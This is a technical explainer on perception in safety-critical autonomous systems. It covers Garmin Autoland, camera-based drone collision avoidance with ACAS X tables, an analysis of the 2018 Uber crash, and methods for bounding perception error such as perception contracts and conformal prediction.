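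According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, the engineers first tried to land with satellite position alone, with mixed results that depended on the quality of the signal that day, and they then added the radar altimeter. To practise safely, they "landed" hundreds of times on virtual runways 5,000 feet above the plains of Kansas. On a demonstration flight, the aeroplane touched down slightly to the left of the painted centreline because Autoland follows the runway coordinates in the database, which do not quite match the paint.

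Autoland cannot account for anything missing from its databases and instruments. The FAA warns that the system does not avoid other traffic and has no information about people or equipment on the runway. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) adds that it will not break off a landing if something blocks the runway and does not respond to TCAS advisories. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), claims that it does respond to them, but the FAA agrees with the UK regulator.

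One of these gaps, the handling of closed runways, has narrowed. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) told controllers that the system does not consider closed runways. By 2024, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, newer versions could read digital closure notices and rule out airports that had clearly closed. This required closures to be published in a form that a computer can read, but no learned perception. The notices don't cover sudden obstacles, such as a fuel truck that broke down on the runway a minute ago.

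Garmin Autoland made its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025 in Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aeroplane lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and Autoland switched on automatically. Reports of an incapacitated pilot were wrong, according to the operator. They came from Autoland's radio messages, which include "pilot incapacitation" as part of a fixed script. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks, and they left the system engaged because they were in icing cloud over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. No instrument on board measures whether a pilot is fit to fly, so Autoland relies on indirect signs, such as low cabin pressure or a long period without pilot input. In this case, cabin pressure was low but the pilots were not incapacitated.

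By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts the Colorado flight as its only recorded activation in service. But IFATCA mentions an earlier case, in September 2024, when an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet and Autoland came on twice for ten seconds before the pilot landed normally. The record therefore contains one emergency landing by Autoland, with two capable pilots watching, and none with an incapacitated pilot.

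Autoland's blind spots are tolerable because without it nobody would be flying the aeroplane. Franklin (2021) stresses in *Emergency Autoland*, written for the European regulator EASA, that the system is for emergencies and is not approved for normal flight. A system that landed aircraft every day would have to detect obstacles such as a fuel truck.

### Range gates and printed markers

Lidar can supply the input to a lookup table if the controller needs only one number from each scan. Driverless carts in factories commonly carry a laser scanner that stops the cart if anything in its path is closer than a set distance, an arrangement called a *range gate*. The software takes the smallest distance in the relevant part of the scan. That distance does not depend on the order or number of points, so it avoids the difficulties of using a whole scan as an input.

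The set distance depends on the cart's speed v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a:

$$\text{stopping distance} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With an illustrative reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the controller is a table with four rows:

| Speed of the cart | Stop if anything is closer than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.58 m |
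| 2.0 m/s | 2.60 m |

A real table needs larger distances because people move. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s covers another 3.7 metres in the 2.3 seconds the cart takes to stop from its top speed. The beams must also be close enough together that a leg cannot fit between them. Beams at half-degree intervals are 3.5 centimetres apart four metres from the sensor.

The cart stops for both a person and a loose sheet of plastic. It doesn't need to distinguish them in a factory, where an unnecessary stop delays the cart by a few seconds, but on a motorway an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

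A camera can also measure the state without a learned network, if someone has put up *fiducial markers*. These are printed black-and-white squares of known size, each with a pattern that encodes a number. The software looks for dark four-sided shapes, straightens each one, reads its pattern and discards any pattern that is not on a list of valid codes. Geometry does the rest. If the marker is W metres wide and appears w pixels wide, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, a marker that faces the camera is at a distance of

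$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

A 16-centimetre marker that appears 40 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels is 3.2 metres away. The image positions of its four corners give eight numbers, enough to calculate the six that describe the marker's position and orientation. Because the formula is known, the effect of a measurement error can also be calculated. An error of one pixel in the width shifts the distance by about 8 centimetres at 3.2 metres and by about 2 metres at 16 metres, since the error grows with the square of the distance.

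Amazon's warehouse robots find their position from codes stuck to the floor in a grid. Like transponders, these markers work only where someone has installed them, so a fence keeps people and other unmarked objects out of the area where the robots drive.

### What these sensors leave out

Many things on streets carry neither a transponder nor a marker. Lane markings are flat paint, which radar does not pick up. Lidar can often detect fresh paint, because it reflects more laser light than asphalt does. A car could also work out its position in the lane from satellite positioning and a stored map, as Autoland does with the runway, but the map is wrong as soon as road works move the lanes.

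Radar and lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian, but a distance measurement does not distinguish a child at the kerb from a post. A car should slow down for the child, who may step into the road. In a table computed by dynamic programming, the two would need different transition models, so the table needs the kind of object as an additional input.

In cruise control, radar measures the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed. Together with the car's own speed, these measurements are enough for a small lookup table or a tree like the two-leaf one that Ashok and colleagues fitted. But it may not be possible to tell what caused a radar echo, and bridges, road signs and manhole covers all return echoes that do not move. Many cruise controls therefore ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for every bridge, so they may not brake for a stopped car. Debris is even harder to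 handle, since a metal can may return a stronger echo than a wooden pallet.

### When learned perception is forced

To check whether direct sensors are enough, a designer can look for two situations that call for different actions but give the same readings on every direct sensor the machine could carry. If such a pair exists, only the camera image distinguishes the two situations, and the machine needs learned perception. Otherwise, a camera with a learned network is optional, and designers usually choose it to reduce cost or weight.

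| What the controller needs to know | Possible direct measurement | Learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| Position of an aircraft with a transponder | Radio reply or ADS-B | Unnecessary |
| Position of a glider without one | Radar that also measures height | A choice, if the aircraft can carry the radar |
| Position of a runway | Satellite position and a database | A choice |
| Whether anything is in front of a factory cart | Lidar range gate | Unnecessary |
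| Whether an object on a motorway is a plastic bag or a concrete block | None that is reliable | Forced |
| Whether a traffic light is red | Radio, where the light broadcasts its colour | Forced everywhere else |

Weight is a common reason to use a camera instead of a direct sensor on small drones. Dolph and colleagues note that radar tends to be heavy for these drones, and use a camera with conventional image processing instead. Another reason is cost. Air & Space's *Automated Landings—Even at Small Airports—Are About to Get Easier* describes a system from the Technical University of Munich that combines satellite position with a camera, because small airports often lack the expensive ground equipment for automatic landings. Both reasons are legitimate, but a safety assessor should ask for a comparison with the direct sensor, including the effect of the extra weight or the cost of the ground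 equipment.

Engineers can also measure the network's errors more easily and reliably where a direct sensor exists. They can mount it on a test vehicle next to the camera and compare the two on every frame, as the North Dakota tests compared radar with radio reports. A drone maker could fly a heavy radar on a larger aircraft for a few months and then leave it out of the product. Where no direct sensor exists, as for a plastic bag on a motorway, people have to label the pictures, which is slower and less certain.

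Before deciding that a network is necessary, the designer can try to remove the pair. Amazon's fence does this by keeping people away from the robots. A lower speed limit can also do it, if the car can then brake harmlessly for both the bag and the block. Where neither is possible, the network only has to supply the missing fact. A car can get the object's distance and closing speed from radar and use the network to tell whether the object is a bag or a block. That adds one yes-or-no input, which at most doubles the size of the table.

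## Placing a learned estimator in front of the table

When no sensor can directly measure an input the table needs, a *learned estimator* has to supply it. This is a trained network that estimates the state from an observation, such as a camera frame. The table stays the same size and people can still inspect it, but its output is now only as reliable as the network's estimate.

### From camera frame to advisory

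For drones too small to carry a radar, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, describe a camera system that lets a drone avoid aircraft that transmit nothing. It weighs 1.6 kilograms and does all its computing on board, in these stages:

1. Six cameras cover 220 degrees horizontally and 48 degrees vertically. The software processes two video streams eight times a second.
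2. A network estimates how far the picture has shifted between two frames because the drone itself moved. The software cancels this shift, so that a moving aircraft stands out from the background.
3. A detector network takes the two aligned frames, each 1224 × 1024 pixels, and marks possible aircraft. For each one it estimates the position in the picture, the size, the distance and the movement since the previous frame. Another network examines a close-up of each candidate and discards those that are not aircraft.
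4. A tracker links detections from successive frames into one track per aircraft and converts them into positions relative to the drone. It smooths the track with a *Kalman filter*, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.
5. From the track and the drone's own motion, the software calculates the intruder's speed and heading. Together with distance and bearing, these are most of the inputs of the horizontal table in ACAS X.
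6. A controller picks a manoeuvre.

Up to 50 times a second, ViSafe's controller calculates the smallest change to the planned flight that keeps the two aircraft a set distance apart, rather than looking up a manoeuvre in a table. Kapoor and colleagues argue that small drones in dense traffic need a finer choice of manoeuvres than ACAS X offers, which could make the tables too large. An ACAS X table covers every combination of previous advisory and next action, so ten times as many manoeuvres would make it 100 times as large.

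When the controller uses a table, stage 6 is a lookup. Kochenderfer and colleagues designed ACAS X to accept tracks from any source that meets specified performance criteria, and they expected unmanned aircraft to use cameras and infrared sensors.

### What the estimator has to deliver

Engineers can develop the estimator and the table separately only if they first fix exactly what passes between them. They have to choose which values to pass, and a camera measures direction well but distance badly. The formula that gives the distance to a printed marker from its apparent size needs the object's true width, which is unknown for an unfamiliar aircraft. ViSafe detects an intruder reliably once it spans about 14 pixels. In its flight tests, the hexarotor reaches that size at 287 metres and the larger winged drone at 525 metres, so a 14-pixel intruder could be at either distance. The network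 has to infer distance from appearance, and its distance estimates were much noisier than its angle estimates. When a single Kalman filter handled both, the distance errors made the angle estimates worse, so ViSafe filters distance separately.

The countdown τ is easier to estimate in principle because it doesn't require the distance. If an aircraft on a collision course grows from 14 to 15 pixels in one second, it will arrive in 14 seconds, whatever its size. But if the detector measures 16 pixels instead of 15, the estimate drops to 7 seconds. A usable countdown therefore needs many frames or a camera with more pixels per degree.

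Units, signs and reference frames are a common source of mistakes. ViSafe's coordinates run north, east and down, so an intruder below the drone has a positive third coordinate. If the table counts altitude upwards, the software has to reverse the sign, or a climb would become a descent. Small mounting errors matter too. If a camera points one degree higher than the software assumes, the estimated altitude of an intruder 1,500 metres away is off by 26 metres. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report Sagetech ND* lists controlling errors between sensors' reference frames as an objective of the North Dakota tests.

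The parts of the pipeline also run at different rates. ViSafe's detector runs 8 times a second and its tracker 24 times, while ACAS X reads its table once a second. Each estimate therefore needs to include the time the camera took the frame, so that the software can correct for the delay.

The estimator also has to output how uncertain each value is, which the DeTect radar in North Dakota did not do. Detector networks usually output a confidence score, but a score of 0.9 can be treated as a 90% probability only if someone has checked that nine in ten detections with that score are real.

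An empty report is the hardest output to specify. It can mean that the camera searched the sky and found nothing, that cloud or glare blocked the view, that the intruder was too far away or outside the field of view, or that the software crashed. The estimator should therefore report which part of the sky it searched and how likely it was to detect an aircraft there, and signal faults separately. If the interface reduces all of these cases to "no intruder", the table gives the same advice when the lens is covered as when the camera has searched a clear sky and found nothing.

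### Averaging over a belief

A *belief* is a set of possible states with a probability for each. The averaging over candidate states in ACAS X is a method called QMDP, and its formula for a belief b is:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and Q(s,a) is the table entry as before. Katz and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about the present state from uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next, which dynamic programming already accounts for in the table entries.

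Suppose the detector reports a faint object that has a 10% chance of being an aircraft on a collision course. With invented values, the averages are:

| Action | Value if the sky is empty (90%) | Value if there is an intruder (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 0 | −1000 | −100 |
| Climb | −10 | −50 | −14 |

The aircraft climbs, although the sky is probably empty. A controller that considered only the most likely state would stay level. With these values, climbing is better whenever the probability of an intruder is above about 1%.

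Now suppose the detector misses the intruder and the software sets the probability that one is present to 0%. Staying level then averages 0 and climbing averages −10, so the aircraft stays level, even though that action is worth −1000 in the true state. Averaging copes with noise because the true state, or one close to it, is among the candidates. Here the true state has zero weight, so its values don't affect the average.

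A better tracker would lower the probability step by step instead of going straight to 0%, according to the detector's *recall*, the share of the aircraft present that it detects. With a recall of 95% and no false alarms, each frame without a detection multiplies the odds of an intruder by 0.05. If the tracker was 99% sure of the aircraft, the odds start at 99 to 1, and four missed frames bring the probability below the 1% threshold. At eight frames a second, that takes half a second.

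This calculation treats every frame as an independent chance to detect the aircraft. But an aircraft in front of a dark hillside may stay undetected for dozens of frames because of the same background, so half a second without a detection is much weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Developers should measure how long misses last as well as how often they happen.

The gradual approach also does not help with an aircraft the detector has never picked up. The probability then starts from the chance that an aircraft on a collision course is nearby at any given moment, which is far below 1%. A system that climbed at such a low probability would be climbing all the time.

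QMDP also gives actions no credit for improving the camera's view. Dynamic programming calculates the table entries as if the controller will know the exact state from the next second onwards, so a slight turn that brings a blind spot into the picture has no value if a better view is its only benefit.

### Training the detector on costly misses

Because the table cannot compensate for an aircraft the detector misses, the detector should above all avoid misses that lead to collisions. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these from harmless ones. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues use the controller to calculate how much each miss adds to the risk of collision, then train the detector to reduce that risk.

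Their controller is a table loosely modelled on ACAS X, with five inputs: whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude, its relative vertical rate, the previous action and τ. The actions are to climb, to descend or to do nothing. The detector is a 7.2-million-parameter version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detection network, and the researchers trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It supplies only the first input. Once it detects an intruder, the aircraft interrogates the intruder for the rest.

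They calculate the cost of a miss in four steps:

1. Run 10,000 simulated images through a detector with ordinary training, and fit a small network that predicts the chance of a miss from the relative altitude and τ.
2. Set up a new Markov decision process in which the "action" is the detector's result, a hit or a miss. After a hit, the aircraft does what the table advises for the true state. After a miss, it does what the table advises for an empty sky.
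3. Give each encounter a cost when τ reaches zero, equal to 150 minus the vertical separation in metres.
4. Work backwards from τ = 0 with dynamic programming, as for the collision avoidance table itself.

The result is a *risk function* ρ(s, ε), the expected final cost if the detector makes error ε in state s and then misses aircraft at the rates from step 1. It is also a lookup table, which a desktop computer calculates in under ten seconds. A designer who doubts the miss rates from step 1 can replace the expected cost with the average of only the worst outcomes.

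The importance of detecting an aircraft in state s is then the difference between a miss and a hit:

$$w(s) = \rho(s, \text{miss}) - \rho(s, \text{hit})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder at the same altitude is 15 seconds away, and failing to detect it raises the expected cost from 20 to 90, so the weight is 70. Two seconds before the collision, the expected cost might be 145 whether or not the intruder is detected, because no manoeuvre can still help, so the weight is zero. The weight is highest in states with just enough time left to escape. VIPER uses a similar difference to choose training examples for a decision tree.

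Corso and colleagues use the risk function to generate training images in which states with a high weight appear more often. They also add the risk to the training loss, which rewards confident detections more in states where a miss is more dangerous.

The detectors were tested in 1,000 simulated encounters. Both aircraft flew straight at 45 to 55 metres per second and met roughly head-on after 40 seconds. Without a manoeuvre, every encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft being less than 100 metres apart horizontally and less than 50 metres apart vertically. Each version of the detector was trained three times. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were real aircraft.

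| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk added to the training objective | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| More images of high-weight states | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Recall hardly changed, so the improvement came from which aircraft the detector found rather than how many. Comparing the detectors by precision and recall alone would have shown almost no difference. Precision did not fall either, so the new detectors were not just reporting more aircraft everywhere.

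Corso and colleagues say that the method gives no safety guarantee, and 63% of the baseline's near-collisions remained. The test also left out much of the problem. It treated each frame separately, with no tracker to follow an aircraft through a missed frame, and its head-on encounters kept the intruder in the camera's view almost all the time. The risk function does not penalize false alarms, since they do not cause collisions in this model.

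The most serious limit is that the intruder must carry a transponder, because the aircraft gets altitude and τ by interrogating it. TCAS finds such intruders without a camera. For a glider without a transponder, the camera would also have to estimate altitude and τ, and the risk function would have to cover errors in those estimates.

A second experiment in the same paper does cover such errors. A network estimates the angle and speed of a pendulum from pictures, and a rule-based controller keeps it upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, estimates of 0.4 and 0 are equally wrong, but the first still produces a push in the right direction and the second produces none. Adding the risk to the training objective raised the average time before the pendulum fell too far, from 234 to 492 steps out of a possible 500. The gain shrank when the researchers counted only the very worst outcomes,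 probably because failure then looked unavoidable in most states.

### Camera systems since 2025

*Detect and Avoid function for UAVs using ACAS Xu for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Brivio, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full design. Its system feeds tracks from a radar and an infrared camera to precomputed tables that follow the ACAS Xu standards. The camera visually confirms that an object is there and helps track it, and the radar measures distance, which a camera estimates badly. The tables weigh collision risk against energy use. Brivio and colleagues tested the system in a simulator that generates realistic sensor data, but not in flight.

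Industry has also been moving in this direction. Aviation Week's *Iris, Sagetech Partner On BVLOS Collision Avoidance* reports a plan to combine Iris Automation's camera detector with Sagetech's ACAS X module, which would also receive ADS-B reports. Kapoor and colleagues still describe using ACAS Xu with camera input as relatively unexplored.

Their own tests are the best evidence of how well the camera part works. They simulated 12,000 encounters in ten kinds of weather and light, all on courses that would bring the aircraft too close, and also flew real ones:

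| Position of the intruder | Too close in simulation | Too close in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

The system prevented nine in ten of these conflicts when the intruder appeared against the sky, but fewer than one in ten when it appeared against the ground, where it is harder to pick out. The controller was the same in both cases, so the difference most likely comes from perception, and a table behind the same cameras would probably have the same problem. The controller has a mathematical safety guarantee, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only if the cameras never miss an aircraft.

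*Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques* (Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues, 2026) avoids the distance problem by replacing the table with a neural network. A detector finds the intruder's pixel coordinates, and a second network, trained by trial and error, turns them directly into a manoeuvre. This works in simulation without a distance estimate, but it leaves no table in physical units for an engineer to inspect.

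### The 2018 Uber crash

A pipeline can also fail when its sensors detect the object in plenty of time. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and assumed that they stood still. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

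| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
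| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits for automatic braking.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits. The software then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

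The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Uber's car used driving rules rather than a lookup table, but a table also needs an object's speed and heading, so it would be just as vulnerable to a tracker that discards the object's history when its class changes. The interface should therefore keep an object's track separate from its class. Passing a probability for each class, instead of a single label, would also make the predicted path steadier. Probabilities alone might not have been enough in Tempe, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian,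 and a class with zero probability would not affect the averaged path.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to use all of an object's earlier positions even when its class changes. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other improvements, so this result does not show how much the track history alone would have helped. A developer can test the effect of class changes separately by replaying recorded tracks with altered class labels and checking how far the predicted paths move.

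## Setting limits on perception error

A verified table that takes its input from a learned estimator keeps the machine safe only while the estimate is close enough to the true state. The designer therefore has to decide how wrong the estimate may be, build that much margin into the table, and collect evidence that the estimator stays within the limit.

### A braking rule with a margin for error

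Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.

A camera network supplies the distance 20 times a second and overestimates it by up to 4 metres. When the estimate is just above the braking threshold, the lorry could be 4 metres closer than estimated, and the car travels another metre before the next estimate arrives. The threshold therefore has to be 25 + 4 + 1 = 30 metres for the car to always stop in time.

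Now fog raises the largest error to 10 metres. When the estimate reads 30 metres, the lorry may be only 20 metres away, and the car hits it at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} \approx 9 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 32 km/h. The rule and the brakes work exactly as designed, but the limit of 4 metres no longer holds.

A threshold of 36 metres would allow for the network's error in fog, but the car would also brake early in clear weather. If the network can also underestimate the distance by 4 metres, the car would sometimes brake 40 metres from the lorry, 15 metres sooner than it has to. No threshold helps if the network fails to detect the lorry.

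The rule also allows very large errors in some states. While the lorry is at least 26 metres away, any output is harmless, because the car can still brake at the next update. An error of 50 metres at a distance of 150 metres is therefore acceptable. Below 26 metres, the output must be 30 or less. Average accuracy is the wrong thing to specify, because a network with an average error of one metre still breaks the rule if it outputs 31 when the lorry is 25 metres away.

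### The two conditions of a perception contract

A *perception contract* is a stated limit on perception error, for each state, within which the controller stays safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the controller never leaves if its input is correct, and let M(s) be the set of estimates that the contract permits in state s. The conditions are:

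- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(s).
- **Correctness:** from every state in R, the controller's action leads to another state in R, whichever estimate in M(s) it receives.

Together they imply that the machine never leaves R. In the braking example, R contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop, and M(s) at 25.5 metres contains every estimate up to 30.

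A lookup table is fairly easy to check for correctness, because a program can go through the states and look up every action the table might return for each one. If the permitted error spans three grid values in each of four variables, each state requires 81 lookups. The 120 million states of ACAS Xu would then require about 10 billion lookups, which is manageable. The check is harder if the system averages over a belief, because the action then depends on a whole set of probabilities.

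Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that developers can test conformance but not prove it, because nobody has a formula for the pictures that a camera will take in a given state.

Their lane-keeping example also shows that the choice of R matters. They first required the car to move closer to the centre of the lane at every step. A car just right of the centre violated this requirement whenever the network placed it just left of the centre, even though the car was in no danger. When they relaxed the requirement near the centre, many regions that had seemed unsafe turned out to be safe. A contract that looks impossible to meet may therefore only need a less strict definition of safety.

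### Fitting the limits to data

The most direct way to get a contract is to measure the network's errors and draw a boundary around them. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early version of the idea, fits a set of simple shapes to the estimates, one for each region of the state space. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, also let the software look for the weather in which a contract is possible. For a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, the procedure is as follows:

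1. Sample many aircraft positions and lighting conditions, and record the network's estimate for each.
2. Fit a curve that gives the typical estimate for each position.
3. Fit a radius around that curve, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
4. Calculate where the aircraft could go if every estimate fell somewhere within the radius.
5. If it could leave the approach corridor, drop the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, divide the starting positions into smaller groups and repeat.

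A standard formula gives the number of samples. To be 1 − δ sure that the measured share is at most ε too high, the developers need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With δ = 0.1% and ε = 1%, that is about 34,500. Strictly, the formula applies to a boundary that someone chose before drawing the samples. Here the same samples determine the boundary, so a fresh test set is better evidence.

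After 12 rounds, the software had removed much of the very dim and very bright light, along with a patch of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed in the corridor, while eight out of ten in the removed conditions left it.

The weak point is step 3, which required only 90% of estimates to fall within the radius, while the safety calculation in step 4 assumes that all of them do. At ten estimates a second, a network that just meets the target would produce about 230 estimates outside the radius during the 230-second approach. In the 30 test landings, 1.4% of estimates fell outside, and one aircraft left the predicted region, though it still landed safely. For a drone that flies through gates, Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70% because its perception was so sensitive to conditions. These contracts are useful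 for finding bad weather, but they do not prove that a landing is safe.

They also treat weather as a few adjustable numbers. The landing study varies the brightness and the angle of the sun. A later version of the method, in Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, varies brightness and snow on Google Earth pictures of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. A wet runway or a dirty lens is not covered unless someone adds a number for it. Li and colleagues say that even for the conditions they vary, the result holds only if those conditions are as common in service as in the sample.

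### Contracts stored as decision trees

A radius around a typical estimate is a crude limit, because the harmless errors may lie mostly on one side. Astorga and colleagues store the contract as a decision tree instead. A learning program fits a tree that accepts all the recorded safe estimates. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would steer the car out of the safe set. If the solver finds one, the learning program adds it to the examples as forbidden and fits a new tree.

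One of the resulting trees covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing slightly towards it. Let y be the true offset in metres and θ the true heading in radians. The network estimates their negatives, d and ψ, so with perfect perception y + d and θ + ψ are both zero. The tree is:

1. Is y + d + θ + ψ, the position error plus the heading error, at least 0.163? If no, go to test 2. If yes, go to test 3.
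2. Is the heading error θ + ψ below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees)? If yes, accept the estimate. If no, reject it.
3. Is the sum from test 1 below 0.415, and is y + θ − ψ at least 0.859? If both, accept. Otherwise, reject.

An engineer can read this tree but probably would not have guessed it. The limit depends on both errors together and, in test 3, also on the car's position.

Astorga and colleagues fitted such trees to 24,144 simulated images and tested them on 800 simulated drives. The trees correctly classified 99.9% of new estimates in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, and 88.6% in the other regions. The training images show three kinds of road by day and at dawn, so the trees provide no evidence about rain or night.

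### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a limit that holds with a known probability, without assuming how the errors are distributed. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies it to whole runs of a machine. For the braking car, engineers would make 199 test drives with an accurate reference sensor on board and record the largest error in each drive. For a 95% guarantee, the limit would be the 190th smallest of these 199 errors.

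The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the next drive comes from the same process as the test drives, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The chance that it takes one of the first 190 is 190/200, or 95%. The general rule for M drives and a permitted failure rate α is to take the number in place

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Jahanshahi and Chen then enlarge every obstacle by this error limit, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between measurements. They compute the safe region on a grid, so the result is again a table with the usual limit on the number of variables.

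The rule also determines how many drives a strict guarantee takes. For a failure rate of one in a million, the place in the list exceeds M unless there are at least 999,999 drives. Conformal prediction can support a claim of 95% or 99%, but the much lower failure rates aviation usually demands would take an impractical amount of testing.

The ranks rely on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the drives, including the new one, carries no information. This assumption fails if the test drives took place in summer and the next one is in December. The guarantee is also an average over all drives. If one drive in 20 is in fog and the limit fails in all of those, the 95% guarantee is still true but worthless to anyone driving in fog. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of both problems. A developer can calibrate separately for known conditions such as fog, rain and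 night, but this multiplies the number of drives needed.

Using the limit can also invalidate it, because a car with a larger margin brakes earlier and passes through different states, where the network's errors may be different. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a shift in the data that the calculation has to allow for. The simple remedy is to set the margin first, then repeat the test drives with it.

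Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured what happens when exchangeability fails. Their network takes a picture of a satellite and outputs a set of possible positions and orientations. Because there are few labelled pictures from orbit, they calibrated on computer-generated images and tested on real photographs. In up to 43.5% of the test images, the set did not contain the true answer, and nothing in the output would have warned the spacecraft.

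They then used an image-translation network to make the synthetic pictures look like the real ones. This leaves the satellite's position unchanged, so the labels stay valid. After recalibration, these silent failures dropped to at most 3.3%. The correction restored the promised coverage for guarantees of up to 90%, but not for stricter ones. It also needs real pictures, which can be unlabelled, from the conditions in which the spacecraft will fly.

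### Bounds from camera geometry

For objects of known shape, engineers can derive the limit without sampling weather. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) start with a flat object such as a stop sign or a runway marking. From its dimensions and the camera's focal length and resolution, they calculate the black-and-white picture the camera would produce from any position. They use this calculation to train a network and certify a maximum error in its pose estimates.

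The certificate depends on four conditions. The object must be fully visible, and the camera must be within a fixed range of positions. Two clearly different positions must not produce the same picture, which rules out some views of symmetrical objects. For example, a blank octagon looks the same after a 45-degree turn. The real picture may differ from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels.

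Weather matters only through that last condition. Rain, glare and dirt are all covered as long as they change few enough pixels. This guarantee is clearer than any that a fitted set gives for unfamiliar weather, but the designer still has to find out how often real conditions exceed the pixel limit. The method also doesn't work for pedestrians, animals or debris, because the calculation needs a fixed shape.

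### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract says which estimates are acceptable for a given true state. On the road, the car has the estimate and not the true state, so it needs the reverse. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses contracts that start from the estimate and give a range for the error. Miao and colleagues built a correction system for cruise control and lane keeping on the same principle:

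1. The perception networks estimate the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the heading.
2. Another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, produces a set of states that could have led to this estimate.
3. The software discards states outside the safe region R and picks the riskiest of the rest, such as the one with the shortest distance.
4. The controller acts as if that state were the true one.

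Tests in a driving simulator covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the real perception networks, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 scenarios, every one with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than the same runs with perfect perception. Comparing them with the uncorrected runs would mean little, since those ended in a collision or outside the lane. Completion time doesn't reflect some rough driving, however, such as one run in which the system briefly steered much harder than necessary on a slight bend.

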